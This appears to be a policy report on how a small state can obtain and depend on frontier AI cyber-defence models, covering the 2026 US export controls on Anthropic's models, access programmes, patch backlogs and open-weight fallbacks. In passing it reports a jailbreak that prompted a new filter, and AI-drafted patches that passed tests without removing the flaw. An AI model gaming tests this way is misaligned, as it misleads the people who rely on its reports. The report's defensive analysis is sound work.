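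Lutnick granted the first, limited relief on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations while its foreign partners waited. For those few days, an Estonian engineer employed by a listed American company could use the model, but Estonia's cyber agency could not have, even as a member of Glasswing.

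On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and Anthropic announced that access to Mythos 5 had resumed too. The company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

### Why users in allied states had no remedy

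The Commerce Department used export control law, which for most of its history dealt with goods such as machine tools and missile parts. The department can tell a single company by letter that an item now needs a licence, without publishing a rule or holding a hearing. HEAL Security's list of the transfers covered by the June order includes sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreigner on American soil, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

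The deemed-export rule explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff and why alliances made no difference. The order applied according to nationality, so a Norwegian counted as a foreigner just as a Russian did. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users still lost the model along with everyone else.

A hospital in Denmark had no practical way to challenge the order. The department had addressed it to Anthropic, which would also have had to apply for licences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge American agencies in court, which leaves little beyond constitutional claims. The hospital also had little chance of successfully suing Anthropic, because the company was obeying the law and, Woodward and Rogoyski found, customers' contracts gave them no remedy.

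Anthropic had at least one legal argument. Since 2009, the department's guidance on cloud computing had treated computing over the internet as a service and not as an export in itself. A court might have agreed that a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server has not received the model. But litigation takes months, and Anthropic chose to comply the same day and negotiate with the American government. Its customers abroad had to wait for the outcome.

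Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost the models too and had strong reason to press for a quick settlement, which happened to help foreign users. Anthropic now checks the identity and business registration of those who apply for its security programme. In a future dispute, it could more easily cut off only foreign organisations, and fewer people in Washington would notice.

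### What a small state can get now

Access has widened considerably since July. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security functions through other companies' security products. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger scheme with three levels of access, all of which now include Mythos 5.2. To qualify, a defender no longer has to maintain software that 100 million people depend on.

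Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the levels of access. Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people carry out authorised attacks on their organisation's own systems. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer. Specialized Access is for attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows at most 25 users and has no target response time. Anthropic moved the members of Glasswing to this level.

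The important difference for a small state is that Anthropic reviews every request for Specialized Access together with the US government. Velda's grid operator could use Mythos to sort alerts and check its software without asking the US government. But if it wanted the model's full help in attacking the grid's control system, to see what an enemy could do, US officials would take part in the decision and learn which system Velda was worried about.

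These arrangements may soon matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The models already on sale remain available. If vetted defenders receive new models during the pause, a country that relies on the public versions will fall behind them, and possibly behind some attackers.

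### Four routes compared

A state can apply to a supplier's programme like any other customer, negotiate its own agreement, get access through an alliance, or build a testing institute that suppliers want to work with. The table gives a rough comparison. The times for negotiating an agreement and building an institute are estimates because they depend on politics and hiring.

| Route | Main conditions | Cost | Speed | Who can end it |
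|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-access programme | Verified identity, legitimate security work, secure accounts | Usage fees, sometimes offset by credits | Days to weeks, longer for attack testing | Supplier or US government |
| Government agreement | A purpose that both sides value | Negotiable, possibly subsidised | Weeks to months | Either party or US government |
| Alliance body | Membership, and work on the alliance's own networks | Alliance budget | Quick once the alliance has access | Alliance body, supplier or US government |
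| Testing institute | Skills or test facilities the supplier lacks | Permanent expert staff and computing | Years | Supplier or US government |

The US government appears in every row because all four routes give access to American models. The routes differ much more in what they let a country do while access lasts.

The entry conditions for the supplier's programme are mostly good security practice. To join Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor login and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. A small agency can meet these conditions in a few weeks if someone is free to do the work.

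Anthropic's normal approval covers only an organisation's own code and infrastructure. In small states, one central team often looks after dozens of hospitals and town councils, and it needs separate approval to use the model on their behalf. Anthropic says this takes about a week. The team's own staff may then run the model and pass on reports they have checked, but the hospitals and councils may not query the model or see its raw output.

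Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default to watch for misuse, though it exempts some organisations, so it would normally keep a record of any scan of Velda's water system. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store this data in cloud systems they control, but that option is not yet generally available. Until it is, Velda could limit its use of Mythos to software whose flaws it can repair quickly.

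OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but reserves wider powers to end a customer's access. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, whereas OpenAI may suspend or end access, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business". Customers must also cover OpenAI's losses, without limit, if misuse of their accounts leads to third-party claims. Government bodies are exempt if their law forbids such a promise, so its lawyers should check this before the ministry signs.

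Price is a fairly small obstacle. NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month with OpenAI's models. Suppose Velda uses a thousandth of that, or 300 million tokens a month, 90% of them input. Mythos Preview's April price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so Velda would pay $6,750 for input and $3,750 for output. The total is $10,500 a month, or $126,000 a year, somewhat more than one security specialist earns. Velda will probably spend more on the people who check the model's findings than on the model.

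**Government agreement.** A state can ask for better terms than those on the developer's website. The best published example is in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), which describes an agreement announced in September. Public bodies in the United States pay nothing for licences that normally cost $15 per user a month, and half price for usage. On the same terms, a small state with 1,000 users would save $180,000 a year on licences. But the American government is a far larger customer, so OpenAI has more reason to offer it good terms.

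*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that NATO's core institutions get OpenAI's models through the alliance's communications agency. This protects the networks that allies use to plan and communicate, but not a member's hospitals or tax office. Agencies in France, Germany and Poland have their own access, which suggests that they did not consider NATO's a substitute.

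Membership is still useful for learning. At Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, participants built and tested AI agents with OpenAI's security tools. A country with six specialists could send two of them to find out what the models do well before applying for access. But if a supplier or the US government cut off the alliance, all members would at once lose the access they had through it.

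**Testing institute.** Britain obtained early access to frontier models by becoming good at testing them. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government and private testers together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. AISI has since tried two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that both models broke in without human help. A supplier learns something from such a trial that its own testing might have missed.

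Few small states could copy this. Britain started the institute's forerunner with £100 million in 2023 and could recruit from a large pool of researchers. A small state might offer something narrower, such as a realistic copy of a national digital identity system or of a geothermal power station for models to attack. Even then, it would have access only for testing, not permission to run the model on live networks. Being a valued tester also does not ensure that a country's users keep their access, as events in June showed.

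### Iceland and Ukraine

Iceland is the clearest case so far of a very small state obtaining access. *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government announced on 4 November that two state bodies had received access to a specialised OpenAI model. The two are Umbra, which provides the government's IT services, and CERT-IS, the national team that responds to cyberattacks. Their access comes through Government Trusted Access for Cyber, the public-sector branch of OpenAI's access programme, which is part of Daybreak, the company's wider effort to equip defenders.

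OpenAI gave Iceland access even though the country has no frontier laboratory, no army and no market large enough to matter to the company. OpenAI probably agreed because two vetted agencies in an allied country add almost nothing to the risk of misuse and use a tiny share of the company's computing power. Such a small user would also have little leverage if OpenAI changed its terms.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that on 30 April OpenAI announced plans to open the programme to governments "at every level", though it mainly had American federal, state and local agencies in mind. Iceland's announcement came about six months later. That is slower than the two days Anthropic aims for at its lowest level, but a government that had started building a testing institute in April would have only just hired a director by then.

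Umbra and CERT-IS suit the programme's rules. OpenAI allows defensive work for an approved government mission, on government systems, or on protected infrastructure that the government has validated. Umbra runs central systems and CERT-IS can help operators of essential services, so together they cover much of what a small state needs. The programme excludes ordinary company security, resale and use by third parties. An Icelandic bank would have to apply for itself unless the government validated it as protected infrastructure and OpenAI agreed.

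On 25 November, three weeks after the announcement, the city of Reykjavík discovered an attack on part of its network and took several systems offline to protect data. *Iceland Activates Its Cyber Crisis Plan* (Teige, 2026) describes the disruption to residents. It would be unfair to count this as a failure of the new model, since the access belonged to two state bodies, not the city, and three weeks is hardly enough time to train staff. But the attack does show that announcing access changes little by itself. A government that obtains a model for its central agencies still has to decide how municipalities will benefit.

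Ukraine took a more political route. On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly, its consul general in San Francisco and OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, announced a partnership. Ukraine is clearly the weaker party in its dealings with the company, though it is not small by population. According to OpenAI, Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy companies and telecoms.

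The Ukrainian government planned to use the models to sort threats, review logs, inventory its systems, analyse code and confirm suspected flaws. The offer is limited to defending civilian infrastructure. This is a significant restriction for a country at war, where the same power line may serve a hospital and a barracks, and the same specialists may defend both. Iceland is unlikely to face this problem in peacetime.

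*OpenAI, Ukraine partner on 'Daybreak' program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026) puts OpenAI's support for the initiative at more than $1 billion in subsidised tokens. That sum is almost certainly shared with other countries, since OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* had announced a worldwide commitment of the same size three weeks earlier. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use up within six months, and the offer began in the United States, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes. A finance ministry should treat such credit as a temporary discount and budget for the full price afterwards.

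Ukraine has more to offer in return than Iceland does. Few defenders have as much experience of Russian attacks on power and rail systems, and a supplier whose tools help protect Ukraine's power supply gains strong evidence to show other customers. These advantages could help Ukraine get engineers and attention when something goes wrong. They would not help against an order like the one of 12 June, which had no exception for countries at war with Russia.

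Most small states will find Iceland's path easier to follow, because it depends more on a competent agency and an application than on a famous cause. OpenAI may also be receptive, since Baker told the New York audience that the company felt some urgency to reach similar agreements with other governments before attackers obtained comparable tools.

### Was June an aberration?

A government deciding how far to rely on these programmes needs to judge whether Washington will interrupt them again. There is a reasonable case that it won't. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented, and its target, Anthropic, was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use of its models. The Commerce Department lifted the June controls completely after 18 days. Since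 then the administration has let both companies admit many more foreign defenders.

OpenAI had no such feud. Yet Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that in the same month, at the administration's request, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government. This suggests a pattern rather than a personal quarrel, since two companies with very different relations to the White House had to let it decide who could use their best models.

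Official involvement has also become more regular. An executive order of 2 June required federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing what AI models can do in cyber operations. To settle the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and safeguards, so that they could test both before release. Regular testing may prevent another Friday-evening shutdown, because officials will raise their concerns earlier, but it also gives them more opportunities to delay a model or restrict who gets it.

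The two June cases would have affected a small state differently. Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using, and work in progress stopped. OpenAI's customers waited longer for a new model but kept their old ones. A delay is less harmful, as long as attackers do not get a similar model in the meantime. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in AISI's trials, so a delay of a few weeks would use up a modest part of a defender's lead.

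On this evidence, the American government seems more likely to keep choosing who gets the strongest models first than to repeat the sudden worldwide shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce, and the government still has the power it used to issue the order. A published procedure with advance notice and an exemption for allied defenders would be good reason to worry less. A second order, or a string of unexplained refusals for foreign applicants to Specialized Access, would be reason to worry more.

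Velda can plan without settling the argument. Even if its officials put the chance of another withdrawal at only 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one during a five-year contract is still 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Given that risk, Velda can reasonably use Mythos or OpenAI's models every day, provided that no top-tier function would stop working if they became unavailable for three weeks.

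## Turning defensive AI into repaired systems

When a defensive model finds a flaw in Velda's grid software, attackers can still use that flaw until someone confirms it is real, tells whoever maintains the software, waits for a corrected version and installs it on every machine that runs the old one. AI has sped up discovery far more than these later steps, which depend on people a small administration may not have.

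### One flaw from discovery to installation

In 2026 Sławomir Rozbicki, a researcher at CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used AI agents to look for flaws in RouterOS, the software on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) is named after two of the flaws he found, which together let an attacker take over a router without logging in. *AI Helps Uncover MikroTrick Attack Chain in MikroTik RouterOS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AI helped uncover this combination within days. The researchers directed the models, checked the results on real systems and reported the flaws to MikroTik in confidence.

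MikroTik released corrected versions on Thursday 3 September, sooner than the Polish team had expected. It held back the details so that owners could update before attackers worked out the flaws, but some attackers already knew about them. A Russian Linux site's news item, also titled *MikroTrick* (2026), dates the first observed attacks to 2 September at the latest. On Saturday 5 September, CERT Polska's warning, *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), told owners to update immediately and check their settings for signs of a break-in. The next day a Czech response team, CESNET-CERTS (2026), suggested blocking remote login from outside as a simpler alternative.

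Small administrations get stuck at installing updates. Suppose a Veldan town council has a MikroTik router that a contractor set up in 2019 and nobody has looked at since. The council's one IT employee reads the warning on Monday, five days after the attacks began, and may not know that the council owns such a router. Updating it takes the office offline for a few minutes. Finding out whether someone has already broken in is harder, because an update closes the flaw but does not necessarily remove an intruder's account. By 1 October she has to start again. *Critically vulnerable MikroTik devices can be compromised with a single HTTP request* (Naprys, 2026) describes another critical flaw in the same software, with 3.5 million devices exposed.

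Most owners who had kept MikroTik's default settings were safe from the September attacks, because those settings block remote login from the internet. The block worked even on the day attackers knew about the flaw and no patch existed, and required no staff time.

### How many reported flaws get repaired

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, the freely reusable code inside most commercial products. These figures are Anthropic's own, as of 2 November 2026.

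| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside reviewers had checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and they may include false alarms. The company says that human checking is the slowest step and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

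Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. In May they had patched about one in sixteen (97 of 1,596), according to figures Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share patched had doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

A lower count has received more attention. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released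 a fix, whereas 217 counts only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

Anthropic's dashboard probably gives a more accurate count of repaired flaws than its ledger. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 fixed ones in the ledger. Over the next two months the dashboard figure rose by 208 and the ledger figure by 15, which suggests that Anthropic is slow to update the ledger. Anthropic and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, both have an interest in the argument. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

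Anthropic does not know how widely owners have installed the 629 patches, so it is unclear how many systems they protect. Organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to a Moody's study that Infosecurity Magazine covered in October.

### Why maintainers fall behind

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick. Of 34 Anthropic reports that curl has published, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six low severity and had yet to assess nine. Stenberg finds AI very good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security.

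Others can do much of this checking before a maintainer sees the report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. These figures also come from suppliers. Without such filtering, the work falls on maintainers, who are often volunteers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern.

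AI can also draft the repair, with mixed results. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password had two models patch six serious and complex flaws. The models often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers concluded that skilled engineers still had to supervise. Newer models have since replaced the two they tested and may well do better, but a ministry should check that on its own code first.

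Velda has to install other people's patches. It also has to repair its tax system and population register, because it maintains them and no one else will.

### Evidence from NATO and the EU

OpenAI, the supplier, reports in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that NATO's use peaked at 300 billion tokens a month. That figure measures only how much text the models read and wrote, and a team could use billions of tokens on scans whose results nobody acts on.

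ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed about 84, or 95 percent. News reports on NATO's programme also mention this figure, although it comes from the EU review. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), the review reportedly tested source code and not live applications, so it gives little evidence of whether an attacker could reach the flaws.

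The contrast with curl, which rejected more than half of its reports, may partly reflect different definitions, since a maintainer can confirm that a bug is real without agreeing that it endangers anyone. Curl's code has also been examined far more than most, so the flaws that are easy to find are gone.

ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and Zorz reports that fixes have been released for all four. The number is small, but a government paying for a model should ask how many flaws now have fixes before it asks about tokens or findings.

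The Crossed Swords exercise, held from 2 to 6 November, addressed the shortage of skill. But *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the participants were specialists and had help from OpenAI. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to how a town council would cope alone.

### Organisations that cannot absorb new defences

In "Absorptive Capacity" (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends on what its people already know. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that military innovations spread more slowly when they require armed forces to change how they work, even among countries that can afford them.

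The cybersecurity analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organisation cannot protect itself properly. Such organisations lack money and expertise, and they are too small to make a supplier fix anything. The idea predates frontier AI, but it describes a Veldan water company well. The company faces stronger attackers whether or not it is ready, while stronger defences help only if someone there can understand a report and act on it.

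OpenAI's $1 billion offer also covers training and technical support, according to Help Net Security. Velda should ask for as much of both as it can get, because the water company has nobody who can use the credit.

### A backlog in Velda

Velda's central security team has six people who can each spend 25 hours a week on repairs, or 150 hours in total. Its model produces 10 findings in week 1. The number rises by two a week as the team scans more systems, and levels off at 24 in week 8. Checking a finding takes three hours, near the bottom of Stenberg's range. Half the findings are real, and each of those takes another 12 hours to repair, including testing and installing the fix. A finding therefore takes an average of 3 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 hours, so the team can handle at most 16 a week.

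| Week | New findings | Hours needed | Backlog at week's end, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 144 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 162 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 180 | 42 |
| 7 | 22 | 198 | 90 |
| 8 | 24 | 216 | 156 |
| 12 | 24 | 216 | 420 |

The queue outgrows the team in week 5, although the 12-hour backlog could pass for a temporary delay. By the end of week 8 the backlog exceeds a full week's work, and then grows by 66 hours every week. After a year it stands at 3,060 hours, or more than 20 weeks of work. ENISA (2026) expected in July that open-weight models might match the then-current frontier models within 9 to 12 months, so by the end of that year attackers could be finding many of the same flaws with free software.

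Hiring a seventh specialist raises capacity to 175 hours a week, still short of the 216 needed. If better evidence from the model cuts checking from three hours to one, the weekly load falls to 168 hours, which is still too much for six people but just manageable for seven. Switching off the systems that produce a third of the findings cuts the original load to 144 hours, which six people can handle. These figures are invented, but a real team could get its own by timing its next twenty findings.

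The order of repairs also matters, because attackers use few of the known flaws. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. Velda should not sort its repair queue by the model's own severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Raieste and colleagues would prioritize the flaws that attackers are using against the country and set repair deadlines that the regulator can enforce.

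Velda's agency can also overload councils with findings. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large volume of findings. The agency could do the same with each council, except when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

### Closing systems and enforcing standards

Raieste and colleagues say a system should be retired if it has no owner. They also want the regulator to cap the number of internet-facing services and privileged accounts at each supervised organisation, and to lower the cap every year. Exposed systems deserve this attention because flaws in internet-facing software were the most damaging way into EU institutions for two years running, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*.

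Ministries will object that somebody still needs the old system, and sometimes they will be right. A forgotten payroll portal may hold pension records that one clerk consults every January. Velda can disconnect the portal from the internet, keep the data and wait to see who complains, a method IT staff call a scream test. It should wait at least a year before deleting anything.

For the systems that remain, the Estonian white paper proposes a short list of security controls that every regulated organisation must apply. Independent auditors would check the most critical systems, whose owners could no longer certify themselves. The regulator could suspend an unsafe system, much as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, or force it onto its fallback. Either measure would be temporary and subject to court review.

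This power is hard to use in a small country. An airline can usually borrow another plane, but Velda may have only one payment system, and everyone involved knows that the regulator will not switch it off without a working substitute. Deadlines can also fail. A water company may not have the staff to install a patch within three days, and ordering it to do so may only lead it to report patches it has not installed. Velda should therefore offer a shared team that installs urgent patches for small operators, and fine only those that refuse the help.

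### Legal powers to act within hours

The Polish warning of 5 September told router owners what to do. A Veldan agency with the right legal powers could also have ordered internet providers to block remote login to MikroTik routers until their owners updated them. Velda has only a handful of providers, so this would take a few phone calls.

Raieste and colleagues want parliaments to grant such powers in advance, for specific conditions and only within the country's own jurisdiction, and courts to review their use afterwards. They prefer a contract with the operator where it can achieve the same result. Within set rules, AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for a person.

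Emergency powers that let an agency act before a judge approves can help it stop an attacker who needs only three hours. But defenders make mistakes, and a false alarm can cut off a hospital. If a court later rules against the agency, the ruling cannot undo the harm to patients. Emergency powers also tend to widen, and a tool for inspecting network traffic can end up being used to watch citizens.

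Later review is therefore adequate only for actions that the agency can quickly reverse. Velda's law could allow the agency to block a connection for 72 hours but not to delete data. It could also exempt hospitals and emergency lines unless their operators agree, and require a duty judge to approve any extension. The agency should publish each use of the power once the danger has passed, and rehearse with the providers so that their engineers recognise a genuine order.

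### Reservists and the Cyber Defence League

Raieste and colleagues recommend a single national team for the rarest skills, backed by reservists and volunteers whom the state could not afford to employ permanently. Estonia already has such a reserve in the Cyber Defence League, formally the cyber unit of the country's volunteer Defence League. The unit grew out of the response to the 2007 cyberattacks. Estonia does not publish its exact size, but outside estimates range from about a hundred to a few hundred members.

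Its members are mostly IT specialists with day jobs in companies and public bodies, with some lawyers and other professionals. A 2013 legal study for NATO's cyber defence centre by Kadri Kaska, Anna-Maria Osula and Jan Stinissen lists their main tasks as training, exercises, sharing knowledge and supporting civilian authorities in a crisis. Practising with the national response team beforehand teaches volunteers whom to call and shows the team what they can do.

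Volunteers would be more useful for simple jobs that are the same everywhere than for Velda's backlog. After the MikroTik warning, for example, they could have visited town councils, updated the routers and looked for intruders. A hundred volunteers giving four hours a month would supply 400 hours, which is more than the backlog grows in a month. But they would need supervision, would work slowly on unfamiliar software, and would have to be vetted before working inside the grid's control system.

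Many of these volunteers would also be needed at work. If an attack hits the banks, the reservists who work for banks will stay there, and a country with few specialists will have counted the same people twice. Before relying on its reserve, Velda should ask each employer which members it would release during a national attack, and plan with only those members.

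## Keeping a fallback the country can run itself

If an American supplier had to cut Velda off, as Anthropic did in June 2026, Velda's central team would lose the model it uses to find flaws and sort alerts. An open-weight model on machines the government controls could take over most of that work. It would do some of the work less well, and it would be ready in time only if Velda had already bought the machines and practised the switch.

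### What a copy of the weights provides

A model's weights (its trained parameters) come as large files. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the benefits of holding them: the developer receives no data, users can adapt the model to their own tasks, and no provider can change or retire it.

A fallback also needs accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), power and cooling, and engineers who can keep the serving software running. Velda's other systems must be able to send requests to the new model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the model's files locally, because a government can shut down a download site or hosting service as easily as it can cut off a closed model.

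A copy goes out of date. The model has no information about flaws published after its training unless staff supply it with each request. Velda would have to replace its copy two or three times a year and repeat its tests each time.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026 Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The second is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

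| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model until then. It scored 24 percent and reached step 11 on the network.

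The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ordinary customers get the American models with safeguards that block some of the same work, so the results overstate what a defender with only a public account would lose by switching to Kimi. They are a better guide for Velda, which would be giving up a trusted-access model with fewer restrictions.

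A country choosing a fallback for security work should look at security tests, because general rankings can be misleading. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of overall ability when it was released, according to Interconnects, but it got only about halfway through the network.

### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and made its weights public in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is Kimi K3 with much more training on practical tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

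The model did less well in everyday use. It placed first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since closed models reached the same performance. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, had been released two days earlier and was about six months behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months for January to May.

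The gap in cyber work looks wider. UK AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and up to seven on simulated networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

| Type of work | Open-weight model | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka, December |
| General | Ergo | 6 | Raschka, December |
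| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | UK AISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the cyber gap since October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it scored 81 percent on one hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. It would have scored 90.5 percent if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Removing that material also reduced some of the ability defenders would want in a fallback.

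Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Velda should therefore compare models on its own code, which no model developer has seen.

A model six months behind the frontier can still do difficult security work. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to write working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender could use the same ability to decide which patches to install first.

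### How many chips, and what they cost

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The files for Kimi K3 are larger than that. Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured them at 1.56 terabytes. The storage format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes, and Moonshot presumably stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Spheron, another cloud company, points out that the extra size prevents a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips from loading the model.

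The chips also need memory for the text of each request they are processing. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips have 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for requests. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight B300s or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest set-up, and says that sixteen of the older B200 chips are needed.

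*Kimi K3*, the guide for the rival program SGLang, also covers running the model on 32 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Using these chips would free Velda from relying on American hardware, but the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that doing so could breach US export rules.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which in practice means a full rack. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor's analysis of recent purchase orders, prices a rack of 72 chips at about $5 million. The single-server figures below are scaled down from the rack price, so they are rough.

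| | Eight-chip server | 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $550,000 | $5 million |
| Price once installed | $630,000 | $5.7 million |
| Power | 15 kW | 132 to 140 kW |
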